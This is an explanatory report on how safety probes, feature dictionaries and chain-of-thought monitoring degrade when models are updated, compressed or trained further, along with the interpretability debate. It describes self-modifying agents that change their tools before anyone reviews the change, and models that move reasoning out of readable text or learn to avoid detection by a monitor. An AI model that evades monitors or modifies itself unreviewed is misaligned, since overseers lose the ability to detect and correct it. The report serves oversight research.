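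This history was easy to follow partly because the Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its archive or its rule for choosing parents. Other systems lack some of these restrictions. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. Unless such an agent has to wait for approval, a reviewer would see a change only after the agent had started using it.

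### Why monitors go out of date

A probe used as a safety monitor usually calculates one number from a model's activations x:

score = w · x + b

The probe flags the input if the score reaches a threshold T. The weights w, the offset b and the threshold T come from one version of the model and stay fixed when the developer updates the model. If the update turns the feature's direction by an angle θ, the probe's response to the feature falls to cos θ of its former strength, which is 82 per cent at 35 degrees and zero at 90.

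Duan tested probes for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and whether a request that sounds dangerous really is. The tests used two models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two kinds of update. Quantisation stores the weights less precisely so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run, and fine-tuning trains an adapter. Duan measured the probes by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, such as a harmful request, scores higher than a negative one. A perfect probe has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

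| Update | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Fine-tuning a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.8% |

These percentages cover 2,520 combinations of probe, layer, model and update. Many of the combinations are closely related and they come from two models, so the percentages don't give a general failure rate. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in performance in 57 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent for probes for dangerous-sounding requests. When Duan trained new probes on the updated models, they typically recovered 98 per cent of the lost performance. The information was still in the models, but in a different direction from the one the old probes measured.

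Some probes still work after much larger changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes for harmful requests to later models derived from the same base, including chat models and distilled reasoning models, which learn from another model's outputs. The probes' AUC stayed similar in four model families, although the relevant direction had turned by up to 35 degrees. A turn of that size leaves most of the signal in place, which helps explain the result.

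#### Thresholds that drift

A monitor can become unusable while its AUC stays the same, because AUC measures only the order of the scores. If the scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1 per cent of them. If an update then raises every score by 1.3, harmful requests rank above harmless ones as often as before, but the same threshold flags about 15 per cent of harmless requests.

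Shire and Kim (2026) found a very similar case in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They set thresholds to flag 1 per cent of harmless requests, then replaced the models with publicly released updates. In the worst case, the share flagged rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. It at least doubled in 8 of 9 comparisons in the first part of the study. In the second part, it at least doubled in 2 of 9 and fell by at least half in one. AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 comparisons, and every probe would have passed Duan's criteria.

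#### Feature dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder can also become outdated when a model changes, because it learns its dictionary from one version's activations. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied published dictionaries for Google's Gemma models to versions with some of the weights removed. In the original Gemma 3 1B, the dictionary failed to account for 1.1 per cent of the variation in the activations. After half the weights were removed, this rose to 2.4 per cent with a careful method and 7.7 per cent with a cruder one that simply removed the smallest weights. The cruder method also cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5.

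Further training may worsen a dictionary's fit to the model more than pruning does, because pruning is meant to preserve the model's behaviour. He and colleagues found that a dictionary fitted to the output weights of the final Pythia-160M failed on early checkpoints. However, the early checkpoints and the final model are much further apart than two releases of a finished model would normally be, so this result is little evidence of how quickly a dictionary stops working after release.

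### Re-validation after each update

The easiest way to check a probe is to run stored harmless requests through the new model and count how many the old threshold flags. Shire and Kim tested a similar check, which estimates the share flagged from the average and spread of the scores. In the first part of their study, it caught 92 per cent of the cases in which that rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 90 per cent of the others. A check based on AUC caught 2 per cent of the same cases. Resetting the threshold using the stored requests restored the intended rate in all nine main comparisons. Testing whether the probe still catches harmful requests also requires labelled harmful examples.

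If the feature's direction has turned, a new threshold is not enough. Duan ran unlabelled prompts through both models, used the results to fit a map from the new model's activations back to the old model's, and left the probe unchanged. This recovered at least half of the lost AUC in all 111 cases that needed repair. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version of this method preserved the AUC but left the false-alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. A team that realigns a probe therefore needs to reset its threshold afterwards.

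Dictionaries and circuits take more work to recheck when a model's weights change. Low reconstruction error doesn't show that a dictionary feature still has the same meaning or effect, so checking a dictionary requires re-examining the text that activates its important features and repeating the steering or ablation tests. Checking a circuit requires repeating its ablations on the new weights.

Even an agent whose model never changes needs some of these checks. The Darwin Gödel Machine's model keeps the same weights throughout, but after some edits to the agent, a probe attached to the model would be applied to different kinds of text, such as a comparison of several attempted solutions. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* warns that a threshold set on one dataset does not transfer to another.

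A model that updates its own weights leaves the least time for checking. SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds to apply and test one self-edit. If a deployed system made lasting updates at that pace, the checks would have to run automatically, and its developers would have to decide in advance which results should block an update.

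## Telling a gain in efficiency from a change in behaviour

A developer deciding whether to block an update needs to know whether the new model does the same job with fewer resources or has started doing a different job. Some internal changes look like savings. In Pythia-1B, for example, the set of neurons used for verb agreement shrank, but whether that made the model more efficient depends on the definition of efficiency.

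### Three meanings of efficiency

In Varma and colleagues' theory of grokking, a circuit is efficient if it produces a given output score with small weights. Smaller weights don't reduce the amount of computation, because the network still performs the same multiplications, as in the two-weight toy network.

A circuit can also be efficient because it uses fewer components for the same task. This doesn't reduce computation by itself either, because a standard network calculates every neuron for every input, including neurons that contribute nothing. Nothing is saved until someone removes the unneeded neurons or later training repurposes them.

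Efficiency can also mean using less computation, memory, time or energy for each answer. Engineers can measure these savings directly, and often achieve them by pruning weights or whole components, or by quantising the model. Quantisation can make a model much smaller without removing any components, so a model can need fewer resources to run while its circuits stay as large as before.

### Equal accuracy with different answers

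All three meanings assume that the job stays the same, and engineers usually check this by comparing accuracy. Suppose two checkpoints each answer 95 per cent of 1,000 questions correctly, and 20 of their 50 errors are on the same questions:

| | Second checkpoint right | Second checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First checkpoint right | 920 | 30 |
| First checkpoint wrong | 30 | 20 |

On 60 questions, one checkpoint is right and the other is wrong. Researchers call these changes flips. *Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future* (2026) explains why accuracy can hide them:

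accuracy change = (wrong to right − right to wrong) / total

flip rate = (wrong to right + right to wrong) / total

Here 30 new correct answers cancel out 30 new errors, so accuracy doesn't change, but the flip rate is 6 per cent. If accuracy is 95 per cent both before and after a change, the flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 per cent. A user could be much worse off if the new errors were about drug doses and the new correct answers were about film trivia.

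Networks can also lose correct answers within a single training run. In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) recorded each time a network went from right to wrong on a training example. Networks forgot some examples repeatedly and never forgot others.

Some flips occur without any change in the model, because it was restarted, run on different software or given its inputs in different groups. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) cites Blagojevich and Sunderland, who count only the flips beyond those. If a restart alone flipped 10 answers in 1,000, about 50 of the 60 flips above would still need an explanation.

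### Compression as a controlled test

Many things change at once during ordinary training, but when engineers compress a model, they know what they removed. Researchers can then test how much the model's behaviour changes when its accuracy barely changes.

#### What pruning does to unusual images

Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, ran an early test of this kind on networks that sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and also tried quantisation. They tested whether accuracy on each class had changed by more or less than overall accuracy, and counted the images on which the networks' most common answer had changed.

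| Compression | Accuracy (%) | Classes affected | Images affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68 | – | – |
| 50% of weights pruned | 75.87 | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02 | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60 | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit numbers | 76.65 | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 76.46 | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning 70 per cent of the weights lowered accuracy by less than two points but significantly affected more than a third of the classes. The losses were more concentrated than the gains. Hooker and colleagues used a threshold that about 50 classes in 1,000 would pass by chance, so the 58 classes in the row for 16-bit numbers are little more than noise. The 2,019 images in that row are also reason for caution, because such mild compression should change very little. The networks were probably so undecided on many of these images that any small difference could change the most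 common answer.

The affected images were hard even for unpruned networks, which got only 40 per cent of them right. When people examined a sample, they found that 59 per cent of the affected images showed several objects, compared with 40 per cent of other images, and 20 per cent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 per cent of other images. Some of the apparent damage was therefore on images without a clear correct answer. But in a collection of celebrity photographs, a disproportionate number of the affected images also had uncommon attributes. Heavily pruned networks were also worse at classifying corrupted images. At 90 per cent pruning, they were 40 per cent less accurate than unpruned networks on images with one kind of visual noise, and 8 per cent less accurate on images with altered brightness.

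#### How often quantised language models change their answers

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) tested six ways of quantising language models on seven tasks. Accuracy stayed within about 2 per cent of the original, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers flipped. Only one method, which stored the weights in 8 bits, caused negligibly few flips. Llama-2-70B, the largest model, flipped 3 to 8 per cent of its answers at 4 bits. Pruning and removing whole layers also caused many flips with little change in accuracy.

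The gains and losses nearly balance even though a model usually has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct, and a random change to a wrong answer on a four-option question is right only a third of the time. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers are easier to change because the model's first and second choices are closer in probability when it is wrong. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap for Llama-2-70B averaged 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0 per cent of the model's right answers and 13.2 per cent of its wrong ones.

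In a test with 600 right answers and 400 wrong ones, those rates would mean that 30 right answers became wrong and 53 wrong answers changed. If half of the 53 became right, accuracy would fall by only about 0.4 points, even though 56 or 57 answers had switched between right and wrong.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for reward models, which score answers so that training can favour the better ones. It assumes that quantisation adds random noise of typical size σ to the difference m between two answers' scores. The chance that the model's preference reverses is then

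P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If m is half of σ, the chance is 31 per cent, and if m is twice σ, it is 2 per cent. In all 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, at least 88.9 per cent of flips happened where m was less than twice σ. Flips of this kind are less worrying than flips on questions where the model had a clear preference, but they can still add up. In one reward model with 3 billion weights, 2.68 per cent of preferences reversed while accuracy fell by a statistically insignificant 0.34 points.

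Flips don't necessarily make a model worse to use, and Dutta and colleagues call them only a warning. When GPT-4 graded written answers, every quantised version of Llama-2-70B scored lower than the original, but some quantised versions of smaller models scored higher. The researchers attribute the higher scores to noise in the grading.

#### Later work on counting and explaining flips

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Rababah et al., 2026) later confirmed the basic finding. It compared models with their quantised versions, from 8 bits down to 2, and found that behaviour diverged at moderate quantisation even where accuracy looked unchanged.

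In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Almeida Felicio (2026) studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with 1 to 72 billion weights. She gave each copy the same text as its original and counted how often the two models' most probable next tokens differed. She compared this rate with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' next-token probabilities. For example, if the original gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and the copy gives them 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05, the total variation is 0.04 and the most probable token changes from the first to the second.

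Over many tokens, the share of changed choices was typically 1.05 times the average total variation. Quantisation, pruning, layer removal and random noise all gave similar ratios. Total variation is therefore a good guide to how many choices have changed, but it doesn't show what kind of internal change caused them. It measures how closely a copy follows the original, not how well the copy does a task.

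A model that has simply become less accurate will also flip more answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) separates this effect from other changes by taking the original model's answers and replacing a share r of them with random options:

r = (original accuracy − quantised accuracy) / (original accuracy − 0.25)

The 0.25 is the accuracy of guessing among four options. If quantisation lowers accuracy from 65 to 55 per cent, r is 0.10 / 0.40, or 0.25. This gives an artificial model that is as accurate as the quantised one but otherwise the same as the original. The test then reorders the options in each question and counts how often the answer changes. A quantised model with 0.6 billion weights changed its answer 46.5 percentage points more often than its artificial counterpart, and one with 1.7 billion weights did so 6.7 points more often. The smaller model had become much more sensitive to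 option order than its loss of accuracy could explain.

### Whether two networks use the same mechanism

Two networks can also give the same answers to ordinary questions for different reasons. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, call two networks mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both unaffected. They applied this criterion to networks that sorted small photographs into ten classes. In 60 per cent of the training images, the position of a small box revealed the correct class. They then fine-tuned the networks on 2,500 images without boxes, using either ordinary fine-tuning or their own method, which pushes a network towards a different mechanism. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

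| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Box kept, photograph replaced | 83.4 | 8.8 |

On images without boxes, the two networks' scores differ by less than two points. But when an image had a box, the ordinary network followed it even if the photograph showed something else, while the network trained with the new method ignored it. An engineer who tested only images without boxes would have thought the two networks were almost equally good.

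#### What a loss barrier shows

Nobody can try every possible change to an input, so Lubana and colleagues also looked for evidence in the weights. They moved in a straight line from one network's weights, θ₁, to another's, θ₂:

θ(t) = (1 − t) · θ₁ + t · θ₂

As t goes from 0 to 1, the first network gradually turns into the second. If the loss along the way rises above the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, the networks are separated by a loss barrier. Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if no relabelling of the weights can remove the barrier between them. They show this for a simplified network with one hidden layer, and their experiments on small image networks support it.

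The condition about relabelling is essential because two versions of the same mechanism can have a barrier between them. In the two-weight toy network, the weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) both return 6x for positive inputs, but the weights halfway between them, (4, 2), return 8x. The researchers corrected for swapped units and argue that other symmetries are unlikely to matter much in networks trained by the usual methods.

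Two networks can have no barrier between them and still use different mechanisms. The toy functions f and g both return 6x for positive inputs, but g has a second unit that acts only on negative inputs. Gradually adding that unit to f never changes the output on positive inputs, so there is no barrier on a dataset of positive numbers. Lubana and colleagues also found curved paths of low loss between networks that relied on the box and networks that did not, so such a path isn't evidence that two networks use similar mechanisms.

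In these experiments, fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate usually created no barrier, and the network kept relying on the box. A large learning rate created a barrier, and the network learned to ignore the box. A barrier is therefore a useful warning sign, at least in small image networks, but it doesn't identify what changed.

### The same algorithm with and without spare neurons

Networks that use the same algorithm can still differ in how quickly they learn something new. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks to add numbers modulo 31. All the networks learned to add by rotation, but the researchers could control how many neurons each network used. In ordinary training, weight decay shrinks the weights of neurons that receive only weak gradients. When the researchers made the gradients equally large for every neuron in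 the first hidden layer, nearly all of them stayed in use.

They measured the spread from a, the size of each neuron's outgoing weights:

effective neurons = (Σ a)² / Σ a²

Four neurons with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as 2² / 2 = 2 effective neurons. The ordinary network had about 154 effective neurons out of 256 and was 99.8 per cent accurate on unseen sums. The equalised network had 254 effective neurons and was 97.6 per cent accurate.

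Sager and colleagues then trained both networks on a new operation. The table shows how many epochs each needed to reach 90 per cent accuracy on unseen examples.

| New operation | Concentrated circuit | Distributed circuit | Training from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |

Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently. The concentrated network learned it much faster than the other network, largely because it had nearly unused neurons available. When the researchers deleted those neurons first, it needed 1,204 epochs and lost about two thirds of its advantage. Multiplication doesn't use these frequencies, and both networks learned it more slowly than a new network. When a task needed only a different final step, such as adding 7 to the answer, both learned faster than a new network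 and neither had a consistent advantage.

Here, using fewer components left capacity that the network could use later. It also meant that the network could run with less computation, since the researchers could remove 62 per cent of the concentrated network's neurons, smallest first, before accuracy fell below 90 per cent, but only 20 per cent of the distributed network's. But the distributed network withstood random deletions better.

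An observer could easily miss such a change. When the researchers equalised the gradients of a network that had already learned addition, the effective share of its neurons rose from 60 to over 95 per cent within 300 epochs. The network lost most of its spare capacity, but its accuracy stayed above 98 per cent.

Applying these figures to language models would be rash, because the networks were tiny and did only one task. A neuron in Pythia-1B that no longer matters for verb agreement may still contribute to other tasks.

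### When compression makes further learning harder

An unused neuron is spare capacity only if training can still change it. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) studies loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new tasks. This differs from forgetting because the network may still do its old tasks well.

They prove that plain gradient descent can't leave two kinds of state:

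- A frozen unit doesn't respond to small changes in its incoming weights. A ReLU with a very negative bias, for example, may output zero for every input. The gradient for its incoming weights is then zero, so training never changes them.
- Cloned units compute the same thing and receive the same corrections. If two units both have weights of (2, 3), every training step changes both in the same way, and the network continues to use two units for the work of one.

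The researchers connect these states to low-rank compression, in which a network's features collapse into a few independent directions. This often helps a network generalise when its task stays the same. According to their theory, it also encourages units to duplicate one another, while pressure towards more varied features can freeze units. A network can therefore become better suited to its current task and less able to learn the next one.

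In the experiments, four types of image network learned a series of 40 tasks. As performance declined, the share of frozen or duplicated units rose. This fits the theory but doesn't show that those units caused the decline. The proofs cover exact duplicates and permanently frozen units, which real networks may only approximate. In some tests, gradient noise or dropout helped the duplicated units in artificially cloned networks become different from one another again.

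Someone who counted only the components that affect the output could confuse frozen units with the spare neurons in Sager and colleagues' networks. The two would differ greatly in their value for later learning, so a smaller circuit doesn't by itself show that a network has gained useful capacity.

### Four checks, in order

Before claiming that a reorganisation only made a model more efficient, a developer should measure the saving directly and then look for changes in behaviour. The checks below start with the easiest. A difference on any check can disprove a claim that two models are equivalent, but matching results can't prove it.

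1. Compare the models' answers question by question. If there are more flips than a restart would cause, the developer can rule out unchanged behaviour, even if accuracy is identical. If the answers match, the models may still differ on other questions. Dutta and colleagues made this comparison on Llama-2-70B, and Almeida Felicio compared next-token choices in models with up to 72 billion weights.

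2. Repeat the comparison on unfamiliar inputs, such as rare cases, corrupted text or questions outside the subject of the latest training. This can rule out the possibility that two models with the same test score follow the same rule, but only if someone thinks of an input on which the rules differ. Researchers have used this kind of test on large models. Unrelated questions revealed emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, for example.

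3. Ablate the old circuit in the new model and the new circuit in the old model. If the old circuit no longer matters, the developer can rule out an unchanged mechanism, even if every output matches. Because of self-repair, the test should also remove possible backup components together. Researchers have run ablations across checkpoints of Pythia-1B, and Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between training stages of Tulu-3, a model with about 8 billion weights. Both experiments covered particular tasks, so they leave open what changed elsewhere in the models.

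4. Train copies of both models on the same new data. If one learns faster or forgets more, the developer can rule out that they are interchangeable starting points for later updates. This doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ, because even the toy settings (2, 3) and (6, 1) respond differently to another training step. Sager and colleagues ran this check on tiny networks. Rao and colleagues did something similar with Qwen2.5-14B, where a difference in answer length had looked like resistance to bad advice, so the new training data need as much care as the models.

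## Whether models are becoming easier or harder to read

How much work these checks take depends on how easily people can read the models. By the end of 2026, some evidence suggested that models were becoming easier to read, and some suggested that they were becoming harder. One researcher reported that most neurons in current language models each have a single understandable function. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their models' written reasoning was becoming a poorer guide to how the models reach their answers.

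Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it. The gap can widen even while interpretability methods improve, if models gain abilities faster than researchers can explain them.

### Superposition

Many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns across the same neurons.

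*God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* (2023) illustrates the idea with two neurons that represent five concepts. Treat the two activations as a point on a page, and give the concepts five directions, 72 degrees apart. The reading for a concept is how far the point lies along its direction. With five invented concepts, the readings look like this:

| What is present | Dog | Apple | Heart | Boat | Rain |
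|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| A dog and a heart | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

If the network treats a concept as present whenever its reading is above 0.5, it gets the first case right. In the second, it misses the dog and the heart and detects an apple that isn't there. The scheme is still worthwhile if the concepts rarely occur together. If each of the five appears independently in 1 per cent of inputs, about 5 per cent of inputs contain at least one, but only 0.1 per cent contain two or more.

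Under superposition, the concepts that share a neuron may be unrelated, because many other arrangements would work equally well. Researchers therefore have to separate the overlapping patterns before studying them. This is the main reason they train sparse autoencoders, even though the dictionaries these produce are unstable.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation

In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the examples that convinced the field. He helped to find some of those examples. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and a technical companion paper was still to come when it was published.

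The most famous mixed neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The last two cases are the most useful evidence, because a neuron for animals and cars in general should have responded to the dobermann.

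He also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to be spread across a group of dog neurons. They had thought the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. Checking for a later neuron that reads the combination is a better test than finding a new name for a neuron, since storing a concept this way is useful only if something later reads it.

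He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron gradually comes to respond to related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The connection can be traced through the earlier checkpoints, but the combination might seem arbitrary to someone who looked only at the final one.

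#### Retraining the vision model

When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He has since retrained it with architectural improvements designed to help deep layers learn, keeping the model's size and training data the same. He now judges 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easily interpretable. He thinks faults in the original design overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made their neurons look even harder to interpret.

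He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in smaller networks covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one might have separate neurons for specific kinds. Under superposition, the smaller networks' neurons should instead have combined more unrelated concepts.

This is the strongest evidence in the essay, though it relies on his judgement of what is easy to interpret. Some earlier evidence supports the general claim that a model's architecture affects how easy it is to read. In a 2022 study listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, changing the activation function increased the share of neurons that seemed to match concepts people understand.

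#### Audits of language models

The essay and the Hindustan Times article give these figures for neurons in language models:

| Model | Year of audit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A one-layer model, studied by Anthropic | 2023 | The median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability |
| GPT-2 XL, studied by OpenAI | 2023 | About 1.7% of neurons were interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL, a random sample of 500 neurons | 2026 | About 70% had one main meaning |
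| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | About 90% of neuron poles had one main job |

A neuron in Qwen3-32B can produce positive or negative values, and each of these two directions is called a pole. About 7 per cent of the poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2 to 4 per cent. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of weights, but leaves the details to the companion paper.

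Zvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that going from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like improvement. The two GPT-2 XL figures are more comparable because they describe the same model. The increase between them is far too large to be sampling error, which is about 4 percentage points either way for 500 neurons, so it must come from better tools, a different standard or both.

Cammarata agrees that the exact figure depends on where he sets the thresholds, especially for weak activations. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. His tools analysed only the preceding text, so they listed some of its activations as unrelated when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next.

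He gives another example from a more recent model, where a neuron responded to "pr", some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali gave a similar result. So a neuron's responses can seem disordered because of the tools used to study them. But a researcher who keeps looking until a common theme turns up may find one that the network doesn't use.

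### What the critics dispute

Neel Nanda led the grokking study of addition modulo 113 and now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, he calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, and some of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, was also sceptical.

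In the essay, Cammarata anticipates part of Nanda's objection. He would treat a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with grouped meanings, and he cares more about why the meanings share a neuron than about how many there are. He also thinks of a neuron more as a gate, which lets only some information through, than as a detector for a noun.

*The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026), a sympathetic response, describes an imaginary neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, among other things, because they all come from Italy. The example makes Cammarata's point well, but it also shows how easily someone can find a theme after seeing the examples. A proposed theme is much more convincing if it correctly predicts how the neuron will respond to new examples, including near misses. For instance, a researcher could test whether the neuron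 responds to Italian wine but not to French wine.

Nanda also objects that, even if every label is correct, knowing what single neurons do doesn't reveal what they do in combination. A harmless-looking neuron could contribute to a harmful plan when another is active. GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons form about 47 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Cammarata answers that each explanation narrows down the others, as in a jigsaw, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding one part of it. He hopes this will provide most of what interpretability needs, but calls that hope highly speculative.

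Neurons are also only part of a transformer. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect any one tool to be enough. *Thinking in Silico*, from The Cognitive Revolution, summarises his view that multilayer perceptrons are already fairly tractable but attention needs a different method. Attention matters here because several of the clearest reorganisations, including the handover in Pythia-1B's verb-agreement circuit, happened between attention heads.

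If neurons turn out to be good units of analysis, they should be easier to follow through training than dictionary features. A neuron keeps its position in the network, so researchers can compare it between checkpoints without matching two dictionaries. They would still have to update the neurons' labels, because training can replace all of the main neurons for a task, as it did in one run of Pythia-410M.

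Some of the enthusiasm for the essay also calls for caution. Zvi quotes Evžen Wybitul as observing that much of the early praise came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers were more measured. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. Independent replication is more valuable as a result, though none of this makes the findings wrong.

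### Reasoning that leaves the text

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone who receives this text can check it for signs of trouble. In one experiment on emergent misalignment, a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in o3-mini's chain of thought.

The text is informative partly because long calculations have to pass through it. Information in a transformer moves only upwards through the layers, so a 60-layer model can apply at most 60 layers of processing before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write something down and read it back. If training packs more of the calculation into those 60 layers, fewer steps need to appear in the text. The unwritten steps then exist only as thousands of unlabelled numbers, which people outside the company usually can't see.

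In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports two signs that models are becoming harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol.

These findings are about different things. Anthropic's is about what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. A simple test is to make the model answer immediately and count how many problems it still solves. If one model solves 30 out of 100 multi-step problems this way and a newer one solves 60, the newer one can do more of the reasoning in its activations, though it may still write it out when allowed to.

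Monitorability concerns what a reader can detect from a model's chain of thought, so testing it requires cases where researchers already know what there is to detect. For example, they might add a misleading hint to a question and record whether it changes the model's answer. A monitor, either a person or another model, then reads only the chain of thought and tries to identify the cases where the hint changed the answer. Suppose the monitor flags 90 of 100 such cases for an older model but only 60 of 100 for a newer one, with the same number of false alarms. The newer model's chain of thought is then less monitorable.

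Lindsey gives no figures and does not describe the tests, so his summary shows the direction of the changes but not their size. Both companies were also assessing their own models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi notes in *AI #195*, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol may not apply to the newer model.

A model can be less monitorable without concealing anything. It may skip steps in its written reasoning much as a person who has become good at arithmetic stops writing down carried digits. This is still a safety problem, because a monitor that reads only the text can't distinguish a harmless omission from a harmful one. Training a model against a monitor can also make that monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to avoid detection while continuing the unwanted behaviour.

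### What the Jacobian lens can read

A developer can still look for the missing steps in the activations. In July 2026, Gurnee and co-workers at Anthropic introduced a tool for this purpose, the Jacobian lens (J-lens), in a study of what they call the J-space. The J-lens reads out the concepts that a model represents in its intermediate layers (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*).

Suppose someone asks for the capital of the country where the Taj Mahal stands. A model might answer "New Delhi" without writing "India", the natural intermediate step. If the lens produces "India" from the activations in a middle layer, that is a clue to how the model reached its answer.

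A Jacobian is a table of rates, each showing how much one later number would change if one earlier number rose slightly. These rates vary with the text, so the J-lens averages them over many token positions to get one table per layer. It uses a layer's table to translate an activation from that layer into tokens.

Averaging works poorly when some positions give very noisy rates. If three positions give a rate of 2 and a fourth gives −20, the average is −3.5, which has the wrong sign for three of the four. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's improved version, the J++ lens, sorts similar activations into groups and calculates a separate Jacobian for each. It then combines the groups using learned weights, which in practice mostly discard groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens. They present this work as preliminary.

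A lens like this outputs tokens, so it should be better at showing a step with a short name, such as "India", than a complicated plan. Finding "India" doesn't prove that the model used it. A researcher could check by replacing the activation for India with one for Japan and seeing whether the answer changes to "Tokyo". Like a probe, a lens fitted to one version of a model may need refitting after an update.

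Even a very good lens would not fully replace readable text, because using the lens requires access to the model's activations. If reasoning moves out of the chain of thought, developers may still be able to follow it, but customers and outside researchers who see only the text cannot.

### How research groups responded

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for a safety problem. It tries the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes and reading the chain of thought, and develops something more complicated only if those fail. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team recommends setting a time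 limit and ending with a proxy task to check whether they have found anything.

Feature dictionaries had proved disappointing. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* (2026) recalls that features that had looked precise turned out to be much vaguer on closer inspection. One that seemed to mean "God" could respond to almost any awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no obvious connection. The dictionaries generally did no better than simpler methods at practical jobs such as lie detection.

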